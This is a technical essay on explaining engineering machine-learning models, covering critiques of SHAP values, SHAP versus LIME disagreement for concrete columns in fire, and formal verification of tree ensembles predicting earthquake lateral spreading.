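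SHAP values can also mislead when the model is perfect and the inputs are independent. Suppose a part fails exactly when the machine runs slowly (A) and the temperature gap is narrow (B), and that A holds in 30% of operations and B, independently, in 10%. The baseline failure probability is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. For a failed part, the predicted probability is 0.10 if only A is known, 0.30 if only B is known, and 1 if both are known.

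| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.385 | 0.585 |

Removing either A or B would have prevented the failure, but B gets about 50% more credit than A because it is rarer. In this setup, the difference between the two SHAP values always equals the difference between the two frequencies, here 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

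The credit therefore depends on what happens to other parts. If the factory changed its schedule so that only 5% of operations ran slowly, the same failed part would get about 0.52 for A and 0.47 for B, which reverses the ranking even though the rule and the part are unchanged.

Giving the rarer condition more credit is reasonable for explaining why the part's risk is so far above average, since a rare condition is more informative than a common one. But it is a poor guide to what to fix. Removing either condition prevents the failure, so the engineer should choose whichever is easier to change. An operator can usually change a speed setting in seconds, whereas the temperature gap may depend on the cooling system.

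A part made on a slow machine with a wide temperature gap cannot fail. Its SHAP values are −0.065 for the gap and +0.035 for the speed, which add up to the fall from 0.03 to 0. The speed gets a positive value even though no change of speed could make this part fail.

### The logical objection

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have long criticized SHAP for values like this 0.035. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they argued that SHAP can give more importance to inputs that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to provably relevant ones.

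Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of inputs guarantees a particular prediction if holding those inputs at their values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the others take. The set is minimal if removing any input would break the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the slow machine with the wide gap, the gap alone guarantees "no failure", so the gap is relevant and the speed is irrelevant.

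*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Its model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the output is 1 for any value of input 2 as long as input 1 stays at 1, so input 1 is relevant and input 2 is not.

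The baseline is the average output, 0.75. The expected output is 1 if only input 1 is known and 1.25 if only input 2 is known. Adding input 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel, so input 1 has a SHAP value of zero. Input 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 if added first and changes nothing if added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. A waterfall plot would therefore show a bar only for input 2, the irrelevant input.

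*Explainability is Not a Game* has a similar example, in which a college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the SHAP value of honours status is zero, while household and field of study get non-zero values. If the model instead predicted fewer activities for arts students who are not honours students, honours status would move from last place to first in the SHAP ranking, although this student and her prediction would be the same. The failed part had the same problem when the factory changed its schedule.

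*Explainability is Not a Game* counts such mismatches across every non-constant yes/no function of four inputs, using categories defined in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023). Over 99% of the functions had an irrelevant input with a non-zero SHAP value. In more than 55%, an irrelevant input had a larger absolute value than a relevant one, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant input had the largest of all. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions of this last kind exist for any number of inputs from four upwards.

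The 99% figure is less alarming than it looks, because it would include the simple milling rule "A and B". The 55% figure is more worrying for anyone who uses SHAP to rank inputs.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also tested two published decision trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7%) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (about 17%) for the second. These cases cover every possible combination of input values, and the calculation treats them all as equally likely. Real patients and machines are concentrated in a few combinations, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower. I don't know of a comparable count for a failure classifier trained on sensor data.

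### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the model's expected prediction with a function that equals 1 if a set of known inputs guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. An input's corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

In the two-input example, input 1 guarantees the output and input 2 doesn't, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. For the failed milling part, the two conditions guarantee failure only together, so each gets 0.5. These corrected scores reflect that both conditions were equally necessary, and they don't depend on how often slow running or narrow gaps occur elsewhere. For the slow part with the wide gap, the gap gets 1 and the speed gets 0.

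The scores don't reflect how probable failure is. A bearing with a 51% probability of failure and one with a 99% probability are both classed as "will fail", and the scores only concern whether that class could change. They also don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so a planner can't read them as amounts of risk.

Checking whether a set of inputs guarantees a prediction is also hard for complex models. The group's tool, nuSHAP, checks it only against a sample of the model's predictions. This sample can be the training data, which would make the check unreliable for precise sensor readings. If no other row has exactly the same vibration reading, fixing the vibration "guarantees" the prediction within the sample, and so does fixing almost any other input.

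Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP and SHAP rankings on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and focuses on the top five inputs. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, though their table is more mixed. Average overlap was 0.84 and about 0.7 for the two single decision trees, but between 0.05 and 0.43 for the three boosted-tree models, the type that engineers often use. The comparison shows that the two methods disagree, but not which one would help an engineer more.

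### What "irrelevant" means

One could reply that SHAP was never meant to measure relevance in this logical sense. In the two-input example, input 2 affects the model because it moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5 whenever input 1 is 0. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and the average includes the rows where input 1 is 0. The Shapley axiom that an input gets zero if it never changes the result still holds, because input 2 sometimes changes it.

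Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They write that it would "mystify" them if SHAP values had some meaning that did not mislead people in such cases. They also point to a promise in earlier work on Shapley explanations that an input with no influence on a prediction would get a contribution of zero. Most readers would take "influence" to mean influence on the particular prediction being explained.

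In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) list several things that "irrelevant" can mean: the model's output never depends on the input, the input adds no information once the others are known, or changing the input in the world would not change the outcome. A method can be right about one of these and wrong about another. They also note that although the axiom gives an irrelevant input a value of zero, an input with a value of zero may still contribute if its positive and negative contributions cancel.

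In one of their examples, a first variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and the third determines the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing to the prediction, but a Shapley value that measures the reduction in prediction error still gives it some credit. Suppose the chain runs from a blocked coolant line to a hot tool to a worn tool. An engineer choosing sensors could leave out the coolant reading if tool wear is measured, but should still unblock the line to prevent the wear.

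Some researchers agree with the critics on the theory. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, calls the violated condition very natural in that setting and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

I think the defenders are right about the definition, but the critics are right that SHAP charts are easy to misread, as when an engineer sees a zero and wrongly concludes that the input doesn't matter. The logical definition describes what would change the model's prediction, not what physically causes a failure, so if the model has learned the wrong rule, the inputs identified as relevant will be wrong too.

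### Real trucks and engine sensors

Real maintenance data usually come without a list of failure rules. The Scania truck data are an extreme case because the component is unnamed and the inputs are coded. Dimidov and colleagues found that high values of inputs such as 397_2, 397_3 and 397_8 pushed the prediction towards "about to fail", and interpreted these as signs of accumulated stress and usage.

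Most of the truck inputs are histogram bins, each counting how often some quantity has been in a certain range. For example, if an engineer knew that variable 397 was oil temperature, they could ask whether bins 2, 3 and 8 cover harmful ranges.

A weaker check is possible without the input names. The counters only increase, so if wear causes the failures, high counts should generally point towards failure. For 291_4 and 291_6, low counts pointed towards failure instead. This may be legitimate, since a truck that spends little time in a gentle operating range may spend more in a harsh one, or it may be a quirk of the data. Dimidov and colleagues leave tests on data with named inputs to future work.

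Their confusion matrices, which compare predicted and actual classes, show that the model correctly classified all 262 training trucks in the three intermediate wear classes but only 1 of the 82 in the test set. The model had therefore memorised the training trucks. Dimidov and colleagues also present SHAP plots for these classes and attribute the lack of a clear pattern to the ambiguity of the classes. Memorisation explains the lack of a pattern at least as well, and if it is the cause, there is no reason to look for a mechanism in those plots.

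Maintenance engineers had ways to choose sensors long before SHAP. Three common measures use records of machines that ran until they failed:

- Monotonicity is how consistently a reading moves in one direction. It is the number of rises minus the number of falls, ignoring the sign, divided by the number of steps.
- Trendability is the strength of the correlation between the reading and time, again ignoring the sign.
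- Prognosability is how similar the final readings are across machines. It equals exp(−*s*/*d*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the final readings and *d* is the average change from first reading to last. If bearings typically warm by 30 K before failure and their final temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 K, the score is about 0.90. With a standard deviation of 30 K, it is about 0.37.

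Engineers can calculate these before training any model, so they are a partly independent check on a SHAP ranking. The two partly agree on NASA's simulated turbofan engines, a standard test case. Sensors with steady trends tend to rank high on both, but a model can also rely heavily on a sensor whose final readings vary a lot from engine to engine.

Agreement between SHAP and the older measures is only weak evidence that a sensor reflects the cause of failure, since the older measures also give high scores to any reading that changes as a machine ages. They also score each sensor separately and are designed to detect gradual wear. In the milling data, the temperature gap drifts up and down, so it would score poorly on monotonicity and trendability, yet it is one of the two conditions for the most common type of failure. A SHAP analysis of a properly trained model could detect its influence,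 especially if the gap itself were an input.

Monotonicity would be almost useless for the trucks, because every counter rises by design. The top-ranked time step would get perfect scores for both monotonicity and trendability, though it doesn't measure the component. Prognosability would be more informative, because the time step would score poorly if the components failed at very different ages.

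## A concrete column in fire: SHAP and LIME disagree

An engineer can also check a SHAP explanation by explaining the same prediction with a second method and comparing the results. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (Naser, 2025) compares SHAP with LIME for reinforced-concrete columns in fire. For one column, the two methods gave some inputs opposite signs, so the same input seemed to lengthen the column's survival under one method and shorten it under the other.

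### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a black-box model's predictions near one case and presents the simple model's coefficients as attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may be nearly linear close to any one case. The software creates thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the black-box model on each, and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.

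If the black-box model is highly nonlinear even near the case, no linear model will describe it well there. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied LIME to a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The typical linear model explained only about 55% of the variation it was fitted to.

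*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes how LIME's default version handles tabular data. LIME divides each input's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then builds 5,000 artificial rows by picking a random bin for each input and a value within that bin. The linear model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each input, depending on whether the value is in the same bin as the original. Two concrete columns whose inputs all fall in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from random noise, while a column just across a bin boundary can get a completely different one.

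The default version is also less local than its name suggests. A row's weight is exp(−*k*/(1.5*d*)), where *d* is the number of inputs and *k* is the number that fall in a different bin from the original. A row that matches the original in every input has a weight of 1, and one that differs in every input still has a weight of about 0.51. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees, such as random forests.

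### Naser's column

Naser trained a random forest on 140 fire tests of concrete columns. The forest's eight inputs were the column's width and length, the proportion of steel, the strengths of the concrete and the steel, the thickness of the concrete cover over the bars, the load, and the load's eccentricity (its distance from the column's centre). The forest explained 89% of the variance in the training data and 75% in the test data. Its average error was 23 minutes on the training data and 32 minutes on the test data.

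This model predicts how many minutes a column will withstand a fire, so it is not a failure classifier. Its prediction becomes a pass or fail only when someone compares it with a required rating. Naser uses 120 minutes as the target elsewhere in the paper.

The example column is 330 mm wide and 3,400 mm long, with 4% steel and very strong concrete (96 MPa). It carries 2,800 kN at an eccentricity of 15 mm. Naser lists its fire resistance as 124 minutes. If that is the forest's prediction, the column passes a 120-minute requirement by 4 minutes, an eighth of the average test error. SHAP divides the predicted minutes among the inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs determine whether the column passes. An input that adds 30 minutes would make the difference for this column, but not for one with a predicted resistance of 250 minutes.

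Naser searched for columns on which SHAP and LIME disagreed, counting the inputs to which the two methods gave opposite signs, so the example shows that such conflicts occur but not how often. A bar chart shows the column's results, but the paper's text does not name the inputs whose signs conflict.

Naser considers two of the attributions physically unrealistic: higher steel yield strength increasing fire resistance, and higher eccentricity reducing it. The objection to eccentricity looks like a mistake. An off-centre load bends a column, here with a moment of 2,800 kN × 0.015 m = 42 kN·m, and Naser writes earlier in the paper that a negative effect of eccentricity agrees with fire mechanics. The objection to yield strength is also doubtful, because Naser credits high-strength steel with helping another column last 240 minutes. That column's steel was weaker than the average for its group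 of similar columns (400 MPa against 467 MPa). Plausibility is a weak test of an explanation if one author can judge the same effect both sound and unrealistic.

### Opposite signs can both be right

For a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average (Thackshanaramana, 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*). LIME without bins, a setting Patel used, estimates the weight itself.

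Suppose each extra millimetre of width adds 0.5 minutes of fire resistance and the average column is 350 mm wide. The SHAP value for a 330 mm column is 0.5 × (330 − 350) = −10 minutes, while LIME's coefficient is positive. Both are correct, because the column resists fire for 10 minutes less than it would at average width, and widening it would increase its resistance. Naser normalized the values before comparing them, but dividing by a positive total doesn't change their signs.

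With its default bins, LIME compares predictions inside the case's bin with predictions in general. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient would then usually have the same sign as the SHAP value. Opposite signs would more likely come from curved effects or interactions in the model, or from random noise. An engineer therefore needs to know LIME's settings to judge whether opposite signs are a problem.

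### Three sources of disagreement

Naser calls the conflict the Rashomon paradox, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which characters give different accounts of the same event. In machine learning, the Rashomon effect concerns different models. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as models trained on the same data that perform about equally well, and traces the concern about their feature importances to the statistician Leo Breiman. Naser defines it similarly, but the experiment applied SHAP and LIME to one forest, so it shows disagreement between methods, which has different remedies from disagreement between models.

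| Source | What varies | What stays the same | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between methods | The explanation method | The model and the case | Count the inputs whose signs or ranks differ |
| Rashomon effect | The trained model | The data, the case and the explanation method | Retrain on resampled data, or train other models of similar accuracy, and compare the explanations |
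| Sampling noise | The method's random draws | The model, the case and the method | Rerun the method and report an interval for each value |

### Comparing methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and used their answers to define six measures of disagreement. Suppose SHAP ranks load, width and length as the three most important inputs for a column, in that order, and LIME ranks load, cover and width. Two of the three inputs are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only load has the same position on both, so rank agreement is 1/3. If SHAP and LIME give load the same sign but width opposite signs, sign agreement is also 1/3.

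They then compared six explanation methods on several models. For a neural network that assessed criminal defendants using seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Four of the six methods need gradients, which tree ensembles don't have, so only LIME and KernelSHAP would work on a forest like Naser's.

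Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that the sizes of attributions from different methods are not comparable. However, 19 counted different signs as disagreement, which is a mistake if one method reports slopes and the other reports differences from an average.

### Comparing models

Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP rankings of the inputs only for cases where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In 77% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the top three inputs.

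These figures probably overstate the Rashomon effect, because the logistic regression was less accurate than XGBoost (79.2% against 82.7%) and two models that predict the same class can give it very different probabilities. But the tree ensembles still disagreed a good deal, even though their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

Thackshanaramana also retrained XGBoost with different random seeds and got identical rankings every time. This is weak evidence of stability, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed produces the same model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results from 50 models trained on the same data, each using a random 80% of the rows for each tree. The order was unstable for 23% of input pairs, and for the worst pair it was about as predictable as a coin toss.

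Sometimes equally good models do agree. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), all 27 models of wine quality, from two model families, had the same top input for almost every wine, perhaps because the dataset was fairly simple.

SHAP values can have different units in different models, so comparisons across models should use each input's rank or share. Even then, models can seem to differ when they rely on nearly the same information. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) covers seven classifiers of solar-panel faults. One model's top input was V_g − V_a, the difference between two readings. This difference is nearly a linear function of V_a, which had the largest average share across the seven models.

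For a single case, Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlation over every pair of models. When the average across four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed 34% of the time. These thresholds come from the study's datasets and may not suit fire tests.

### Measuring the noise

KernelSHAP and LIME both sample randomly, so a second run on the same prediction gives slightly different values. For Patel's forest, the rank correlation between two runs was typically 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Patel recommends reporting this variation with any claim that a change has altered an explanation. The same precaution applies to counts of sign conflicts, since an attribution near zero can change sign between runs.

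The noise can be much larger. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran KernelSHAP on a neural network that predicts loan defaults, drawing 100 new reference rows each time. The top-ranked input differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. They also retrained models with the SHAP settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on the smaller datasets, of 392 and 988 rows, and less on those with about 45,000. With 140 fire tests, retraining is probably the bigger source of disagreement. If the model is a forest, TreeSHAP also avoids the random draws.

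To estimate how much retraining changes the SHAP values, an engineer can draw 140 tests at random from the original 140, allowing repeats, train a new forest, and compute the example column's SHAP values against the same reference data. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each input gives an interval. If the interval for yield strength runs from −6 to +9 minutes, the sign of its SHAP value is uncertain, and a disagreement with LIME about that input means little.

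Whitehouse and colleagues derived confidence intervals for an input's mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value over all cases. These intervals concern the true relationship between inputs and outcome instead of one fitted forest. An ordinary interval around the average of a fitted model's SHAP values is usually invalid, because the model's errors bias the average and this bias shrinks too slowly as the sample grows. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that cancel the main part of the bias. They also replace the absolute value with a smooth curve, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero where the usual mathematics fails.

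These intervals do not apply to any single column. They rely on large-sample theory, so 140 tests may be too few. They also assume that input values from different cases can occur in any combination, which is false when one input restricts another, as with the two wall ratios in the shear-wall data. Whitehouse and colleagues cite an existing method for the SHAP value of a single case, but it converges more slowly and requires SHAP values to vary smoothly with the inputs.

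### How practitioners choose

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the pair, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. The most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

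Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure is that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

Engineers who rely on their intuition about columns to choose between the SHAP and LIME explanations defeat one purpose of an explanation. If a forest has learned a quirk of the fire tests, the faithful explanation will look wrong to them, and they will discard it for one that omits the quirk.

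### What agreement can show

When SHAP and LIME agree about a forest, the engineer learns that the explanation doesn't depend much on the method. That is useful, but the two methods share weaknesses. In their usual forms, both run the forest on columns that nobody would build. Developers can also control the amount of disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training neural networks so that explanation methods agree about them, but a network trained this way wouldn't necessarily predict the effects of fire more accurately.

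Agreement between repeated runs can be misleading too. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random reference rows with cluster averages, which made the SHAP values much more stable but also changed what SHAP was measuring. For a decision tree on the loan data, the top three inputs differed markedly from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

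If several accurate models of different kinds agree, the pattern is probably in the data and not a quirk of one model. But the laboratories' choices of specimens could still bias every model, as with the pooled tests of walls and columns, and resampling the same 140 tests would not reveal that bias.

When the methods still disagree after the engineer has accounted for noise and LIME's settings, the engineer can check directly whether the forest predicts that widening the example column would help. This means replacing 330 mm with 340, 360 and 380 mm and comparing the predicted minutes. Several widths are necessary because a forest's predictions change in steps. Finding out whether a real column would gain those minutes requires a heat-transfer and strength calculation or a furnace test.

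## Earthquake ground displacement: SHAP compared with formal verification

Trying a few other widths for a concrete column checks the model only at those widths, while a formal verifier checks a rule against every input in a range. It either proves that the model never breaks the rule in that range or returns an input for which it does. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) used this method on models that predict ground movement in earthquakes and found a prediction that broke a physical rule even though its SHAP explanation looked reasonable.

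### Lateral spreading

Earthquake shaking can liquefy water-saturated soil by raising the water pressure between the grains until the soil temporarily loses its strength and behaves like a dense liquid. The ground can then slide towards a nearby slope or riverbank. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, describe how this sliding, called lateral spreading, cracks the ground and displaces buildings, foundations and buried pipes.

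Kumar used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. A site counts as having spread if remote-sensing images show that it moved sideways by more than 0.3 m, which 42% of the sites did. The models have four inputs:

- *w*, the depth of the groundwater in metres
- *d*, the distance in kilometres to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank
- *s*, the slope of the ground in per cent
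- *a*, the peak ground acceleration, which measures the strongest shaking at the site as a multiple of gravity (g)

The main model is an XGBoost classifier with 100 trees of up to five levels. It correctly classified 82.5% of the 1,459 test sites, compared with about 58% for always predicting "no spreading".

### The reversed effect of shaking

SHAP had already exposed a problem with a model of this kind, in which strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained an XGBoost classifier on 6,505 Christchurch locations, with elevation as a fifth input. The classifier was 84% accurate, and peak ground acceleration had the highest mean absolute SHAP value. But at one site, an acceleration of 0.532 g had a SHAP value of −2.05 log-odds, while at another a weaker 0.376 g had +1.29.

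The model learned this from its training data, in which 83% of the sites above 0.52 g had not spread. Hsiao and colleagues found that a group of strongly shaken sites without spreading lay on higher ground, further from the river. The model was probably using acceleration partly as a clue to location. This helps it predict what happened in Christchurch in 2011, but it would mislead a planner who wants to know what a stronger earthquake would do to the same site.

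### Four physical specifications

Kumar wrote four physical specifications, rules that a model should satisfy for every input within the ranges in the data. In the formulas below, *f* is the model's output in log-odds, so the model predicts spreading when *f* is above 0.

| Specification | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | Do not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | If *w* > 5, then *f*(*w*, *d*, *s*, *a*) ≤ 0 |
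| Shaking | Predicted risk must not fall as shaking increases and the other inputs stay the same | If *a*₁ ≤ *a*₂, then *f*(*w*, *d*, *s*, *a*₁) ≤ *f*(*w*, *d*, *s*, *a*₂) |
| Distance | Do not predict spreading far from a free face under weak shaking | If *d* > 2.5 and *a* < 0.35, then *f*(*w*, *d*, *s*, *a*) ≤ 0 |
| Flat ground | Do not predict spreading on nearly flat ground far from a free face under weak shaking | If *s* < 0.1, *d* > 2.5 and *a* < 0.35, then *f*(*w*, *d*, *s*, *a*) ≤ 0 |

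The 5 m threshold is cautious, because earlier research found that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m. The distance threshold is beyond the furthest documented spreading in Christchurch. The flat-ground rule is a special case of the distance rule, so a model that satisfies the distance rule satisfies both.

### How the verifier works

A tree ensemble consists of yes-or-no tests and a sum, so software can rewrite it exactly as a logical formula. Kumar illustrates the method with two small trees:

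- Tree 1 first tests whether *w* is below 2.5. If it is, the tree adds 0.3 for *a* below 0.42 and 0.5 otherwise. If it is not, the tree adds −0.1 for *a* below 0.42 and 0.05 otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds 0.2 if *d* is below 1 and −0.3 otherwise.

Checking the groundwater specification takes four steps:

1. Turn each tree into a nested "if, then, else" expression.
2. Add up the expressions and the model's constant starting score to get a formula for *f*. For the 100-tree model, this formula has 2,380 leaf values.
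3. Negate the specification. The rule "whenever *w* > 5, *f* ≤ 0" is false exactly when some input has *w* > 5 and *f* > 0.
4. Give this negated rule and the permitted range of each input to a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Kumar used Z3, which belongs to a family called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers.

In the example, when *w* > 5, Tree 1 can add only −0.1 or 0.05. The largest possible total is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which is above 0, so the solver returns a counterexample such as *w* = 5.5, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.45. If Tree 2 added −0.1 instead of 0.2, the largest total would be −0.05, and the solver would prove that no input violates the specification.

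VoTE, an earlier verifier described in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), checks the possible combinations of paths through the trees and stops at the first one that breaks the rule. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), the number of cases VoTE must check can grow exponentially.

The shaking specification is harder to check because it compares two inputs, so the solver needs two copies of the model. The check took 480 seconds for one of Kumar's models. If no single tree's output ever falls as *a* rises, the sum of the trees' outputs can't fall either, so it can be enough to check each tree separately. This took 0.6 seconds for the 100 trees. This faster check can prove that a model meets the specification but not that it violates it, because a rise in one tree may offset a fall in another.

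Ordinary testing can miss violations. Kumar ran the XGBoost model on 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs and found none that broke the distance rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. It was a nearly flat site 2.501 km from a free face, with a 54% predicted probability of spreading. The violations lay in a range of distances only 5 m wide, so they would hardly ever affect a decision. A solver's yes-or-no answer doesn't show how large or serious a violation is.

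Verification also becomes harder with larger models, and Kumar's have only four inputs. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, searched tree ensembles for places where a small increase in one input makes the output jump and then jump back. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Z3 ran out of time on every input for 10 of their 15 models, although a different kind of solver handled most of these.

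### A faithful explanation of a faulty prediction

The XGBoost model broke all four specifications. It broke the groundwater rule at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 5 m. For one counterexample, the model predicted spreading with a probability of 91%, and Kumar computed the SHAP values:

| Input | Value | SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
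| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

The values add up to 2.68. The prediction is 2.31, so the baseline must be about −0.37, or a probability of 41%.

Groundwater depth has the smallest attribution of the four, although it is the reason the prediction breaks the rule. The attribution has the correct sign, since deep groundwater lowers the risk, but it is far too small. If the other three SHAP values stayed the same, groundwater would need a value of about −2.43, roughly 20 times its current size, to bring the probability down to 50%.

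SHAP accurately shows that the model gives groundwater depth little weight at this site, which is the model's error. A waterfall plot shows how much each input contributed, but not how much it should have contributed. Because the plot sorts inputs by the size of their contribution, an input that the model wrongly neglects ends up at the bottom. Kumar also cites the logic-based critique of SHAP, but this example doesn't rely on that critique, because even exactly correct SHAP values can fail to reveal the error.

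Kumar suggests that an engineer would read the plot as a site close to a free face, with strong shaking and a steep slope, and find the prediction reasonable. Kumar didn't test this on engineers, and a careful one might object, since 1.21 km is not close. Waterfall plots also usually print each input's value, so an engineer who knew the 5 m rule could notice the 5.65. But that engineer would be relying on the rule, and could have applied it to the prediction without SHAP.

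### Monotonic constraints

One way to enforce the shaking rule is to train the model with a monotonic constraint, which keeps the predicted risk from falling as acceleration increases. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* guide, the user adds one setting with a number for each input: 1 if the prediction may only rise, −1 if it may only fall, and 0 for no constraint.

The training software then rejects any split that would break the constraint, and it also limits the outputs further down the tree. Suppose a tree splits at an acceleration of 0.42 g, with an output of −0.2 below the split and +0.4 above it. A simple method keeps all later outputs on the low side at or below the midpoint, 0.1, and all later outputs on the high side at or above it, so no later split can reverse the order. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020)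 criticizes this midpoint rule, which the boosting package LightGBM used, for restricting trees more than necessary. It proposes limits that rule out only actual violations.

Kumar trained XGBoost models with constraints on groundwater depth, distance and acceleration. Kumar also trained EBMs, the readable models that Deger and colleagues used for shear walls, with and without constraints.

| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
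|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | 69.3% |
| EBM | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, acceleration constrained | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, all four inputs constrained | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | 67.2% |

Constraints fix the direction of an effect but not its size. Predicted risk can fall steadily with groundwater depth and still be above 50% at 5 m if the site is close to a river. The fully constrained EBM narrowly failed the groundwater rule, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at one input.

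The software could fix this last failure simply by lowering any positive output to 0 whenever groundwater is deeper than 5 m. With this rule, the fully constrained EBM would satisfy all four specifications, because the rule never raises a prediction or changes the direction of the effect of shaking. Kumar mentions limiting the output as a possible extension. The rule would correct the predictions it covers, but the model would still underweight groundwater at 4.9 m.

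### The accuracy cost

Kumar trained 33 model variants, changing the number and depth of the trees in XGBoost and the number of terms for pairs of inputs in the EBMs. Kumar tested whether they obeyed the shaking rule on 120 sampled combinations of the other inputs. The 16 unconstrained variants were about 74 to 84% accurate and almost never obeyed the rule. The constrained variants always obeyed it and were about 68 to 71% accurate, except for the fully constrained EBM at 67.2%. No model that Kumar checked against all four specifications passed them all.

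For the main XGBoost model, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%, or about 190 more mistakes among the 1,459 test sites. Most of the drop probably comes from the shaking rule, since constraining acceleration alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

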